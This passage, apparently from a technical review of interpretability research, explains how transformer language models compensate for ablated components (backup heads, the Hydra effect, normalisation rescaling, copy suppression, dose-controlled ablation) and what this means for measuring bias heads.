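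Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name to output. The logit difference fell by about 5%, far less than expected if the model depended on these heads.

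Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the damaged model to see what had taken over. Some heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. They took the eight strongest that had no other known role in the circuit and called them backup name movers, though they describe the cut-off as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two attend mainly to the subject. Heads that normally lower the right name's score also lowered it less after the removal.

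Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reran the experiment and measured how much the backups took over. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The case therefore involves both redundancy, because the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and self-repair, because they added another 1.11 after the removal.

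Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which reduced the margin by a further 0.57. This is direct evidence that the backups' response protects the behaviour. However, this drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, perhaps because even later components responded to the freezing.

Gong and colleagues found that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any damage. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how deep they were in the network and in how much their removal hurt the task and shifted the model's output. After removing the name movers or one of these sets, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one's own removal now mattered. A known backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time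 when the name movers were removed, but only about 40% of the time, no better than chance, when the other sets were.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model and a different task. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next word. They removed whole layers instead of single heads.

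They started by comparing each layer's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. One would expect ablation to do more damage than the direct effect implies, since it can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. For most layers and prompts it did less. To find out why, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run a prompt normally and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer.
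2. Run it again several times with one attention layer resample-ablated, each time using a different replacement prompt.
3. Record the direct effects of all the later layers in the ablated runs.
4. Add up the changes in those direct effects.

The result is the compensatory effect. If $k$ is the ablated layer, $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the attention and MLP outputs at layer $l$, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the direct effect after ablation minus the direct effect before, then

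$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l>k} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l\ge k} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l)$$

The second sum starts at layer $k$ itself because each MLP comes after the attention in its layer.

In McGrath and colleagues' most detailed example, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose when they ablated attention layer 18, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading word, a behaviour the researchers called erasure. These MLPs lowered the score less when an attention layer that promoted the word was ablated.

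Across all the prompts, the compensation was largest for ablations in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation between a layer's direct effect and the compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. This means that the size of the loss predicted the size of the compensation very well, not that 92% of the loss was restored. The compensation was still smaller than the loss, and the slope of the line was below one for every layer past the thirteenth.

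Other attention layers also took over less than the name "Hydra" suggests. Attention did much of the compensating after early ablations, but the MLPs' share grew with depth. At layer 23, where the compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs that erased less.

The two responses lead to different conclusions about the removed layer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a layer writes a value $x$ and a later component adds $f$. If $f$ is always $-x$, the two cancel, and the output is zero with or without the layer. If $f$ is zero in the intact model and supplies the missing value only when the layer is removed, the output is $x$ with or without the layer. The total effect of the ablation is zero in both cases, even though the layer produces the intact model's answer in the second case and never changes the answer in the first.

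### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire attention layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are unusually uniform. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from the dataset on which the model was trained. They used resample ablation with unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token:

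$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text reduces that effect to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If self-repair is zero, the logit changed by exactly the amount the direct effect predicted. If the head had been helping and self-repair is negative, later components contributed less to the logit without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

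For many heads in the later layers of these models, the rest of the model compensated, on average, for part of the effect lost when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where a given head had its largest direct effect, because most heads contribute very little to most predictions. Their averages may therefore not hold for the rest of the text.

The averages also hide variation in self-repair. For some heads in Pythia-410M, repair varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the original direct effect, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. Other heads showed no clear relation between their direct effect and the result of ablating them, even when the direct effect was large. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple explanation.

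This pattern is much less regular than the 92% from Chinchilla. McGrath and colleagues used one kind of prompt and summed the response over all later layers, and either choice could make the pattern more regular.

### Repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after those in the last layer. The repair came instead from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length.

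Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the number it is divided by, and $L$ the direction that corresponds to the correct token. The original logit is $r \cdot L / S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta H$ and the divisor to $S'$, so the new logit is

$$\frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right)$$

where the direct effect still uses the original $S$. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula in the paper:

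$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the ablation makes the stream shorter, $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every remaining contribution to the logit is scaled up. For example, suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and a 2% change in length offsets almost 40% of the loss.

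Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream gets shorter because components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them support the same word. Removing a vector that points the same way as the rest shortens the total, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it was most active, the divisor fell in 91% of cases after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

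The same effect can distort methods that never remove a head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that an ordinary gradient includes the rescaling, so it can underestimate a component's importance. To correct this, the paper treats the divisor as a constant when calculating the gradient. In principle, this problem could affect gradient rankings of bias heads, such as Jahan's.

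Rushing and Nanda estimate that, when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average in many layers. They averaged over the most active 2% of tokens, counting shares below zero as zero and shares above 100% as 100%, because the averages were otherwise too extreme to interpret. They take the figure as a sign that normalisation matters and warn against reading it as a precise share. In places they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

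In other experiments, normalisation played a smaller role. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 small still gained about 80% as much importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in larger models judging whether statements were true. But they had replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. Normalisation's share of the repair therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and the kind of ablation.

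When bias is measured as a margin, the formula implies that repair through the final normalisation is roughly proportional to that margin. In the example above, replacing the logit of 10 with GPT-2's nurse margin of 1.98 reduces the repair from 0.19 to about 0.03. The final normalisation also can't change which answer scores higher, because it multiplies both scores by the same positive number. But each earlier layer normalises its input too, and a change there can alter what the later heads and MLPs compute.

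### Neurons that stop opposing the head

The erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers can also be traced to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct word's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron's −0.7 disappears as well, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

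They looked for it in the last MLP layer of four models. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before that layer and, for each token, picked out the neuron that compensated most for the head's removal. In most cases this neuron had been lowering the correct word's score and lowered it less once the head was gone. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct word's score, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's opposing effect.

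A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in a layer of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the most helpful neuron often differed from token to token. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most helpful neurons for each token in Pythia-160M, no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens.

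They also picked these neurons after seeing which had helped most, which makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. About 40% of the neurons in the layer changed a little, some helping and some hurting, and many of these changes cancelled out. So the gains from the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

Anti-erasure does not require any component to detect the damage or change its function. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general works this way, with later components responding in proportion to the signal they receive, whether or not anything has been ablated.

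### Why would a model repair itself?

Heads are never removed from a trained model in normal use, so it is odd that training protects against their removal. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which would be expected to produce backup heads.

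But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It could still make self-repair stronger in GPT-2, which could be tested by training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without.

McGrath and colleagues offered a different conjecture, which they call "natural dropout". If training updates sometimes damage a component by accident, a network that can cope with the loss would do better, and training would favour it. None of the experiments here tests this directly, and one small observation doesn't fit it very well. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads that help Pythia-14M work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both,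 so the model had become more dependent on a single head. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one pair of heads in one very small model.

The third proposal, known as iterative inference, is that successive layers refine a shared prediction. Each layer reads the current state of the residual stream and corrects the errors that remain. Under this hypothesis, a name mover copies "Mary" and also leaves a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher removes the name mover, that signal is missing, and a later head copies the name instead. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works.

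Rushing and Nanda give several pieces of evidence for this. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when no heads have been removed. The backups also start moving names when they are given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into its input, the head contributed less the more they added. We would expect this if a head's output signals to later heads that the task is already done.

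Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on the name task. After three passes through the data, one of the backup heads had become a name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. This gives some indirect support to the idea that backups already have the ability and normally use little of it, but it is only suggestive because further training can also teach a head new things.

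More recent evidence comes from models running normally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, it averaged about −0.2, which means that, on average, each layer partly undid what the previous layer had just written.

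This correction develops during the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training but had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also changed how much of the earlier layer's output reached the next one. The next layer opposed that output more strongly as they let more of it through, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks very much like self-repair. This effect was clearest early in the network.

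However, the pattern is absent in GPT-2, where the backup heads were found, so correction between neighbouring layers can't be the general explanation. It is also absent in Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the absence may be connected with dropout, which both families use. They also warn that the compensation they saw after removing a layer's output may have a separate cause.

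Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against iterative inference. The model did not seem to repair the loss of heads that copy from the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, although this was an informal observation. Some circuits also pass information through several heads in a fixed order, and it is hard to see how a later layer could redo an early step. Iterative inference may apply to simple jobs near the output, such as copying a name, but not to the steps that prepare for them.

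Some self-repair can be explained without assuming that it has a purpose. The rescaling in the final normalisation follows from the arithmetic, and an ablation can put a model in a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda expect more of what looks like repair to turn out to be a side effect of this kind. Iterative inference has the best support of the three proposals about training, but it probably explains only part of the effect.

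### Does the same thing happen with bias?

None of these experiments measured a social bias, so they can't show how much self-repair follows the removal of a bias head. Some of the mechanisms should still carry over. GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2 all normalise their residual streams, and researchers have found compensation in several model families, on ordinary text as well as on special tasks. At least some self-repair probably also occurs when a model predicts pronouns after occupations.

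The amount of repair is much harder to predict. In the name task, one answer is right and the model scores it far above the alternatives. The gap is usually smaller for a stereotype, which may draw on several associations that different heads carry. These differences could mean more redundancy and less need for repair, or the reverse. Findings about repair may not even transfer between ordinary language tasks. Gong and colleagues checked whether their ranking of heads predicted measured repair in 12 tests covering four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12.

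In Vig and colleagues' bias experiments, the single-head effects in GPT-2 added up to nearly the joint effect. This suggests that few heads act as emergency substitutes on that task, but it doesn't rule out self-repair by anti-erasure. If a later neuron always cancels 70% of whatever the heads write, the single-head effects and the joint effect are all 70% too small, so the sum still matches.

To detect self-repair, a researcher would have to measure both the head's direct effect on the bias margin and the total effect of ablating it. In the invented example, head A's contribution falls by 1.0 but the margin falls by only 0.3. Self-repair makes up the other 0.7, with 0.5 from head B and 0.2 from the MLP. The researcher should test many prompts and report the spread, because a head that is repaired on some sentences and overcorrected on others could have an average effect near zero.

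Partial repair may not matter much for a rough ranking of heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even when an ablation understates their effects. This would apply to CLIP, where one head clearly stood out. The argument is less reassuring where many heads have small effects of similar size. There, two heads could easily swap places in the ranking if the model compensates better for the loss of one than the other.

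## Do compensating components switch on, or were they already opposing the head?

Removing a head often makes a later component contribute more to the answer. One explanation, recruitment, is that the component is a dormant backup that does little until the head is removed. The other, standing opposition, is that the component was already working against the head, and removing the head lifts that opposition. Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers in GPT-2 small as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition already present in the intact model explains self-repair in general.

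An ordinary ablation can't show whether compensating components switch on or were already opposing the head, because it measures the model only with the head and without it. A component that changes abruptly at some threshold can give the same two values as one that responds in proportion to the head's signal. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that opposed a head and opposed it less once it was removed, but they too compared only the intact model with the ablated one. To learn more, a researcher has to weaken the head's signal in steps.

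### From ablation to dose

Ahmad and colleagues did this with four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked each model whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. Their margin is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one.

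In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, with a very large effect on the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%. The core plays the part that the ablated head plays in other studies. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Record a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a$, and on its partner, $a'$. The midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ is what the two have in common, and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$ is what distinguishes them.
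2. Set the neuron's activation on the original statement to $m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$. The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At +1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the verdict, and at −1 it has its partner's value and signals the opposite verdict.
3. Run the partner statement with the core at the mirror-image value on the other side of the midpoint, and record the activation of a later component.
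4. Put that recorded activation into the run from step 2. The amount by which the margin falls is the later component's contribution, $E(\lambda)$.
5. Repeat at other doses.

A component with a positive $E$ supports the correct verdict, and one with a negative $E$ opposes it. $E$ measures the total effect, so it includes any effect the component has through later layers.

### Ordinary ablations give uncontrolled doses

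Any value $v$ that a researcher gives the core corresponds to some dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two pairs of statements. In the first pair, the core neuron's activation is 8 for the true statement and 4 for the false one. In the second pair, the activations are 9 and 7. The neuron's average activation over the whole dataset is 6.

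| Replacement for the true statement's activation | Value | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 or 9 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| Dataset average | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Value from another true statement | 8 | +1 | 0 |
| Value from another false statement | 4 | −1 | −4 |

Zero ablation goes far beyond reversing the signal here, although its name suggests only removal. Mean ablation removes the signal exactly on the first pair and overshoots on the second, because the size of the change depends on the difference between the two statements, which is small. Resample ablation leaves the signal unchanged, removes it or reverses it, depending on which statement supplies the value.

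The same problem appears in the real data. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation gave an average dose near 0 when true and false statements were balanced, but the dose on a single pair could be as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set was equally likely to leave the signal alone or reverse it. Some of the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda saw from token to token may therefore come from the ablation, which gave each token a different dose.

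### A straight line with two parts

According to Ahmad and colleagues, a later component's contribution between the doses of −1 and +1 follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, using information it gets by other routes. The slope $\gamma$ is the effect of the core's signal on the component's contribution. If $\gamma$ is positive, the component passes the signal on and is called a relay. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens and is called a counterweight.

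Continuing the invented example, let a later neuron have own = −0.1 and $\gamma$ = −0.4.

| Dose | State of the core | The neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 |
| 0 | No signal | −0.1 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3 |

In the intact model, the neuron opposes the correct verdict. Mean ablation on the first pair moves the dose from +1 to 0 and raises the neuron's contribution by 0.4. A researcher would record that as self-repair, although the neuron still slightly opposes the correct verdict and follows the same rule as before. It supports that verdict only when the core's signal is reversed. By contrast, the contribution of a neuron with a threshold might stay at −0.5 until the signal had fallen to, say, a quarter of its strength, and then jump.

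### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components whose fixed weights raise or lower the scores of words like "true", "fake" and "wrong". Most were single neurons, and most of the rest were parts of attention heads. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The components were hand-picked, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is little guide to the rest of the network.

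That test established that the 68 components respond to the core, but not that they respond linearly. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each component at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines' predictions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which the component's contribution varied, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This result required separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With one value for both, the lines predicted Mistral's results worse than a constant would have.

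Since the held-back doses lie between the fitted ones, any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. A slightly bent line cut the squared error to about a sixth of the straight line's. Ahmad and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the response is smooth and close to a straight line. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the line no longer applies.

The largest counterweights responded differently when the core's signal was reversed. A neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong" went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 at full reversal (adding the results for true and false statements). The strongest counterweight in Qwen went from −5.7 to −1.0, so it still opposed the correct verdict, and it began to support that verdict only at more extreme doses. In three of the four models, most of the components that changed sign did so only beyond full reversal (a dose of −1). An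 ordinary ablation, which lands near a dose of 0, would usually make such a component less harmful to the answer without making it helpful.

The same components also responded in versions of the models from before instruction tuning, which suggests that this kind of compensation develops while a model learns to predict text.

### The name task again

Ahmad and colleagues tested the result on components they had not chosen themselves, using the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "John gave a drink to". They varied the signal from two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten of the circuit's heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A head that normally lowers the correct name's score had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five of the other six were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

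One of the three exceptions was a second head that lowers the correct name's score. Its response followed a curve, but the curve straightened when the researchers also controlled the head with the steepest slope. The curve apparently came from that head responding at the same time.

The remaining two exceptions were backup name movers with no measurable slope. One of them, head 6 in layer 10, is Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup. When they removed the name movers, its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Gong and colleagues removed three name movers instead of two, and they used zero ablation, which deletes everything a head writes. The dose, by contrast, changes only what differs between the two names. If a later head responds to a general sign that some name has already been copied, as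 it would under the iterative inference hypothesis, changing the dose might hardly affect it. The measurement may also be wrong, since all ten heads passed the test for a non-zero slope when Ahmad and colleagues used a different comparison value in step 4.

"Opposition" is also a misleading word for what most of the backups do. As a group, they already support the right name in the intact model. For example, a head with own = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = −0.1 contributes 0.2 when the name movers are intact and 0.3 when their signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight because the name movers' signal lowers its contribution, but it supports the right name in both cases.

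### Turning the name movers down

Gong and colleagues ran their own test of gradual removal. They multiplied the output of all three name movers by a number that fell from 1 to 0 in steps of a quarter. At each step they measured the size of the backups' outputs and how much further the margin fell when they also removed a backup. These are averages over the eight known backups:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Margin | Size of backups' output, relative to intact | Further loss from removing a backup |
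|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

The output of matched random heads grew by less than 1%, and their importance did not rise. For the backups, both measures rose in nearly equal steps. The first quarter of the removal had as much effect as the last, which we would expect from a proportional response. If all the backups switched on only when the name movers were almost completely removed, the upper rows of the table would look alike. The experiment therefore fits a standing response better than an emergency switch, even though Gong and colleagues describe the result as recruitment.

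The average could rise smoothly even if each backup switched on abruptly, but at a different point for each head and prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over many prompts, so those lines could hide abrupt switching too. Curves for individual prompts would show whether the backups switch on abruptly.

A gradual response also doesn't show that a component was active beforehand. Gong and colleagues construct a simple case, for a different purpose, that makes this clear. Let $q$ be the strength of the main signal, from 1 (intact) to 0 (removed), and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, which is always 1 unless a researcher removes it. The output is

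$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

Removing the backup changes nothing when the main signal is intact, but causes a drop of 0.5 when the signal is at half strength and a drop of 1 when it is gone. This backup is dormant in the intact model and never opposes the answer, but the effect of removing it grows linearly as the signal weakens. If we treat $q$ as the dose, the backup has own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −1, so it would count as a counterweight.

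A negative slope is therefore compatible with both accounts. The component's contribution in the intact model, own + $\gamma$, distinguishes them. If it is below zero, the component was already opposing the answer. If it is zero, the component was dormant, and if it is above zero, the component was already helping. Many of the true/false neurons were opposing the answer, as was the head with the steepest slope in GPT-2. The backup name movers, on average, were already helping. So the evidence supports the claim that compensation is often a gradual response already built into the intact model, but not the stronger claim that all compensating components oppose the answer in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that become active only under ablation.

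### Why normalisation mattered so little

Ahmad and colleagues attribute 4.5% to normalisation, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated about 30%. The two figures are compatible, partly because they are percentages of different quantities and partly because the interventions differ.

Normalisation repairs a loss only if the residual stream gets shorter, and changing the dose doesn't always shorten it. At doses beyond −1, the core's new activation was larger than any natural value. Let $h$ be the residual stream, $w$ the direction in which the core writes and $c$ the size of the change. The new squared length is

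$$\lVert h + c\,w \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2c\,(h \cdot w) + c^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The change opposes what is already in the stream, so the middle term is negative and shortens the stream. But the last term grows with the square of the change and outweighs the middle term once the change is large enough. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream became longer, so normalisation reduced the later components' contributions instead of raising them.

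Rescaling alone also can't turn opposition into support. The 4.5% comes from the most extreme dose, −7, and at −1 the largest share was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues made this check on one component in each of three models, and they say the result doesn't carry over to ordinary deletion. Someone who zeroes a bias head should still expect repair through normalisation.

### Looking for compensators before removing a head

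If compensators respond in proportion to the change in a head's output, bias researchers should be able to find them with a small change, without ablating the head. A researcher could take the nurse sentence and a matching one about a carpenter, move one head's output a quarter of the way from its "nurse" value to its "carpenter" value (a dose of +½), and see which later components change their contribution to the pronoun margin. The head's output would stay within its normal range, which avoids much of the disruption that a full ablation causes. If compensators respond only to changes above some larger threshold, this test would miss them.

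Ahmad and colleagues also tested a measure that requires no intervention. Using only the model's fixed weights, they compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions to which each later component is sensitive. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But a close match doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. The match also correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with its slope, so it may only identify components that matter for the task.

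Gong and colleagues looked for heads in intact GPT-2 small whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers. Ranking heads this way placed a known backup above another head 93% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone. Their own method, which requires removing the name movers, did only slightly better at 94%. However, when they removed the eight top-ranked heads along with the name movers, removing the heads chosen by their method came considerably closer to matching the effect of removing the known backups. Measurements of the intact model can therefore identify good candidates, but a researcher still has to intervene to confirm what those heads do.

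It is uncertain how far these findings apply to stereotypes. The main evidence for the law comes from one task, with the answer read at one position, and from models in which one or two neurons carry about half the signal. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues needed ten heads to match the full effect on pronouns. Where Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons, changing both moved the later components more than changing either alone, and at small doses sometimes by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The slope measured for one bias head could likewise depend on the activity of the other heads. A true/false task also has only two answers, whereas a model choosing a pronoun can pick "he", "she" or "they". With more than two options there is no longer a single dose, because different later components can respond to different contrasts.

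Existing bias studies have the problem of uncontrolled doses whether or not the straight-line law applies to them. A head's output may differ greatly between "nurse" and "carpenter" but hardly at all between "baker" and "carpenter". Mean-ablating the head could then be a mild dose for one pair and an extreme one for the other, and a bias score averaged over many occupations would mix the two. The scores would be easier to compare if researchers reported the dose for each pair or set it to the same value throughout.

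## What happens when some heads favour a biased answer and others oppose it?

A model can contain a strong push towards a stereotype and still give nearly balanced answers, because other heads push the other way. In this invented example, two heads affect the margin between "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that", and the rest of the model contributes nothing:

| State of the model | Head P | Head Q | Margin | "She" against "he" |
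|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +3.0 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Q removed | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 | 20 to 1 |
| P removed, Q unchanged | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1 to 12 |
| P removed, Q responds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

A model whose two heads contributed +0.3 and +0.2 would have the same margin of 0.5. The two models' answers to this sentence would be indistinguishable, but the models could behave very differently if further training or an unusual prompt weakened one of the heads.

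Removing Q makes the model look far more biased, which shows that Q lowers "she" relative to "he" in this sentence, but not that Q was keeping the model fair. The result here would be −2.5 whether Q responds to stereotypes about nurses, lowers any word that the model is about to predict, or favours "he" in every sentence.

The last two rows show why it matters whether Q's output depends on P's. If Q only counteracts what P writes, removing P also removes Q's contribution. Removing P then changes the margin by 0.5, while removing Q changes it by 2.5. A ranking based on single ablations would put Q far above P, even though P is the head that promotes the stereotype.

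A head can also oppose an answer directly while supporting it indirectly. Suppose a head's output directly lowers the margin by 0.5, but a later head uses that output to find the word "nurse" and raises it by 0.8. Removing the first head would then lower the margin by 0.3. The first head would count as opposing the answer if a researcher measured its direct effect, but not if they measured its total effect.

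### A head that lowers words already predicted

The best-understood opposing heads are in the name circuit of GPT-2 small, where heads called name movers copy the correct name, such as "Mary", to the output. Two other late heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. They are head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10).

It seems odd for a trained model to have heads that work against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. Most of what it does there follows one pattern:

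1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head can do this because the residual stream at "and" already contains the prediction, as a vector close to the one that stands for "love" in the output. The head's weights match that vector to earlier occurrences of the same word. McDougall and colleagues checked this by giving the head simplified inputs, each representing a single word. For 95.72% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when a word was predicted, the head attended to that word more than to any other. For 84.70%, when the head attended to a word, that word was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. On real text, the second figure was 78.24% when the head attended strongly to a word.

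They then reduced the head to this one function. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each word's own score. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

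The 76.9% figure is a share of the head's average direct effect on predictions, not the percentage of occasions on which the head suppresses copying. On the 1% of predictions that the ablation changed most, the share was 88.1%. McDougall and colleagues described what the head does but did not explain when it acts or how strongly.

On ordinary text, copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average. L10H7 also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. In the name task, the word the model is about to copy is correct, so suppressing it looks harmful. Researchers who had studied the head only on that task could reasonably have concluded that its function was to suppress correct names.

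### Why suppression looks like repair

Copy suppression also produces self-repair, just as neurons do when they stop opposing a head that has been removed. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to the name less and lower its score less.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair in the name task works this way. If a later head contributes $x_c$ to the margin before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ afterwards, its share of the repair is

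$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the components after the name movers. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. The backup name movers respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, and more when they haven't. The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. Taking away only the part of the name movers' output that stands for the predicted name changed most of the backups very little.

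Heads that oppose the same answer can also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, L11H10 has less to suppress. Removing L10H7 therefore often makes L11H10 suppress the word more, so the ablation understates L10H7's effect. The same could happen with two heads that oppose a stereotype, in which case each would look unimportant when removed alone.

### Remembered facts against the prompt

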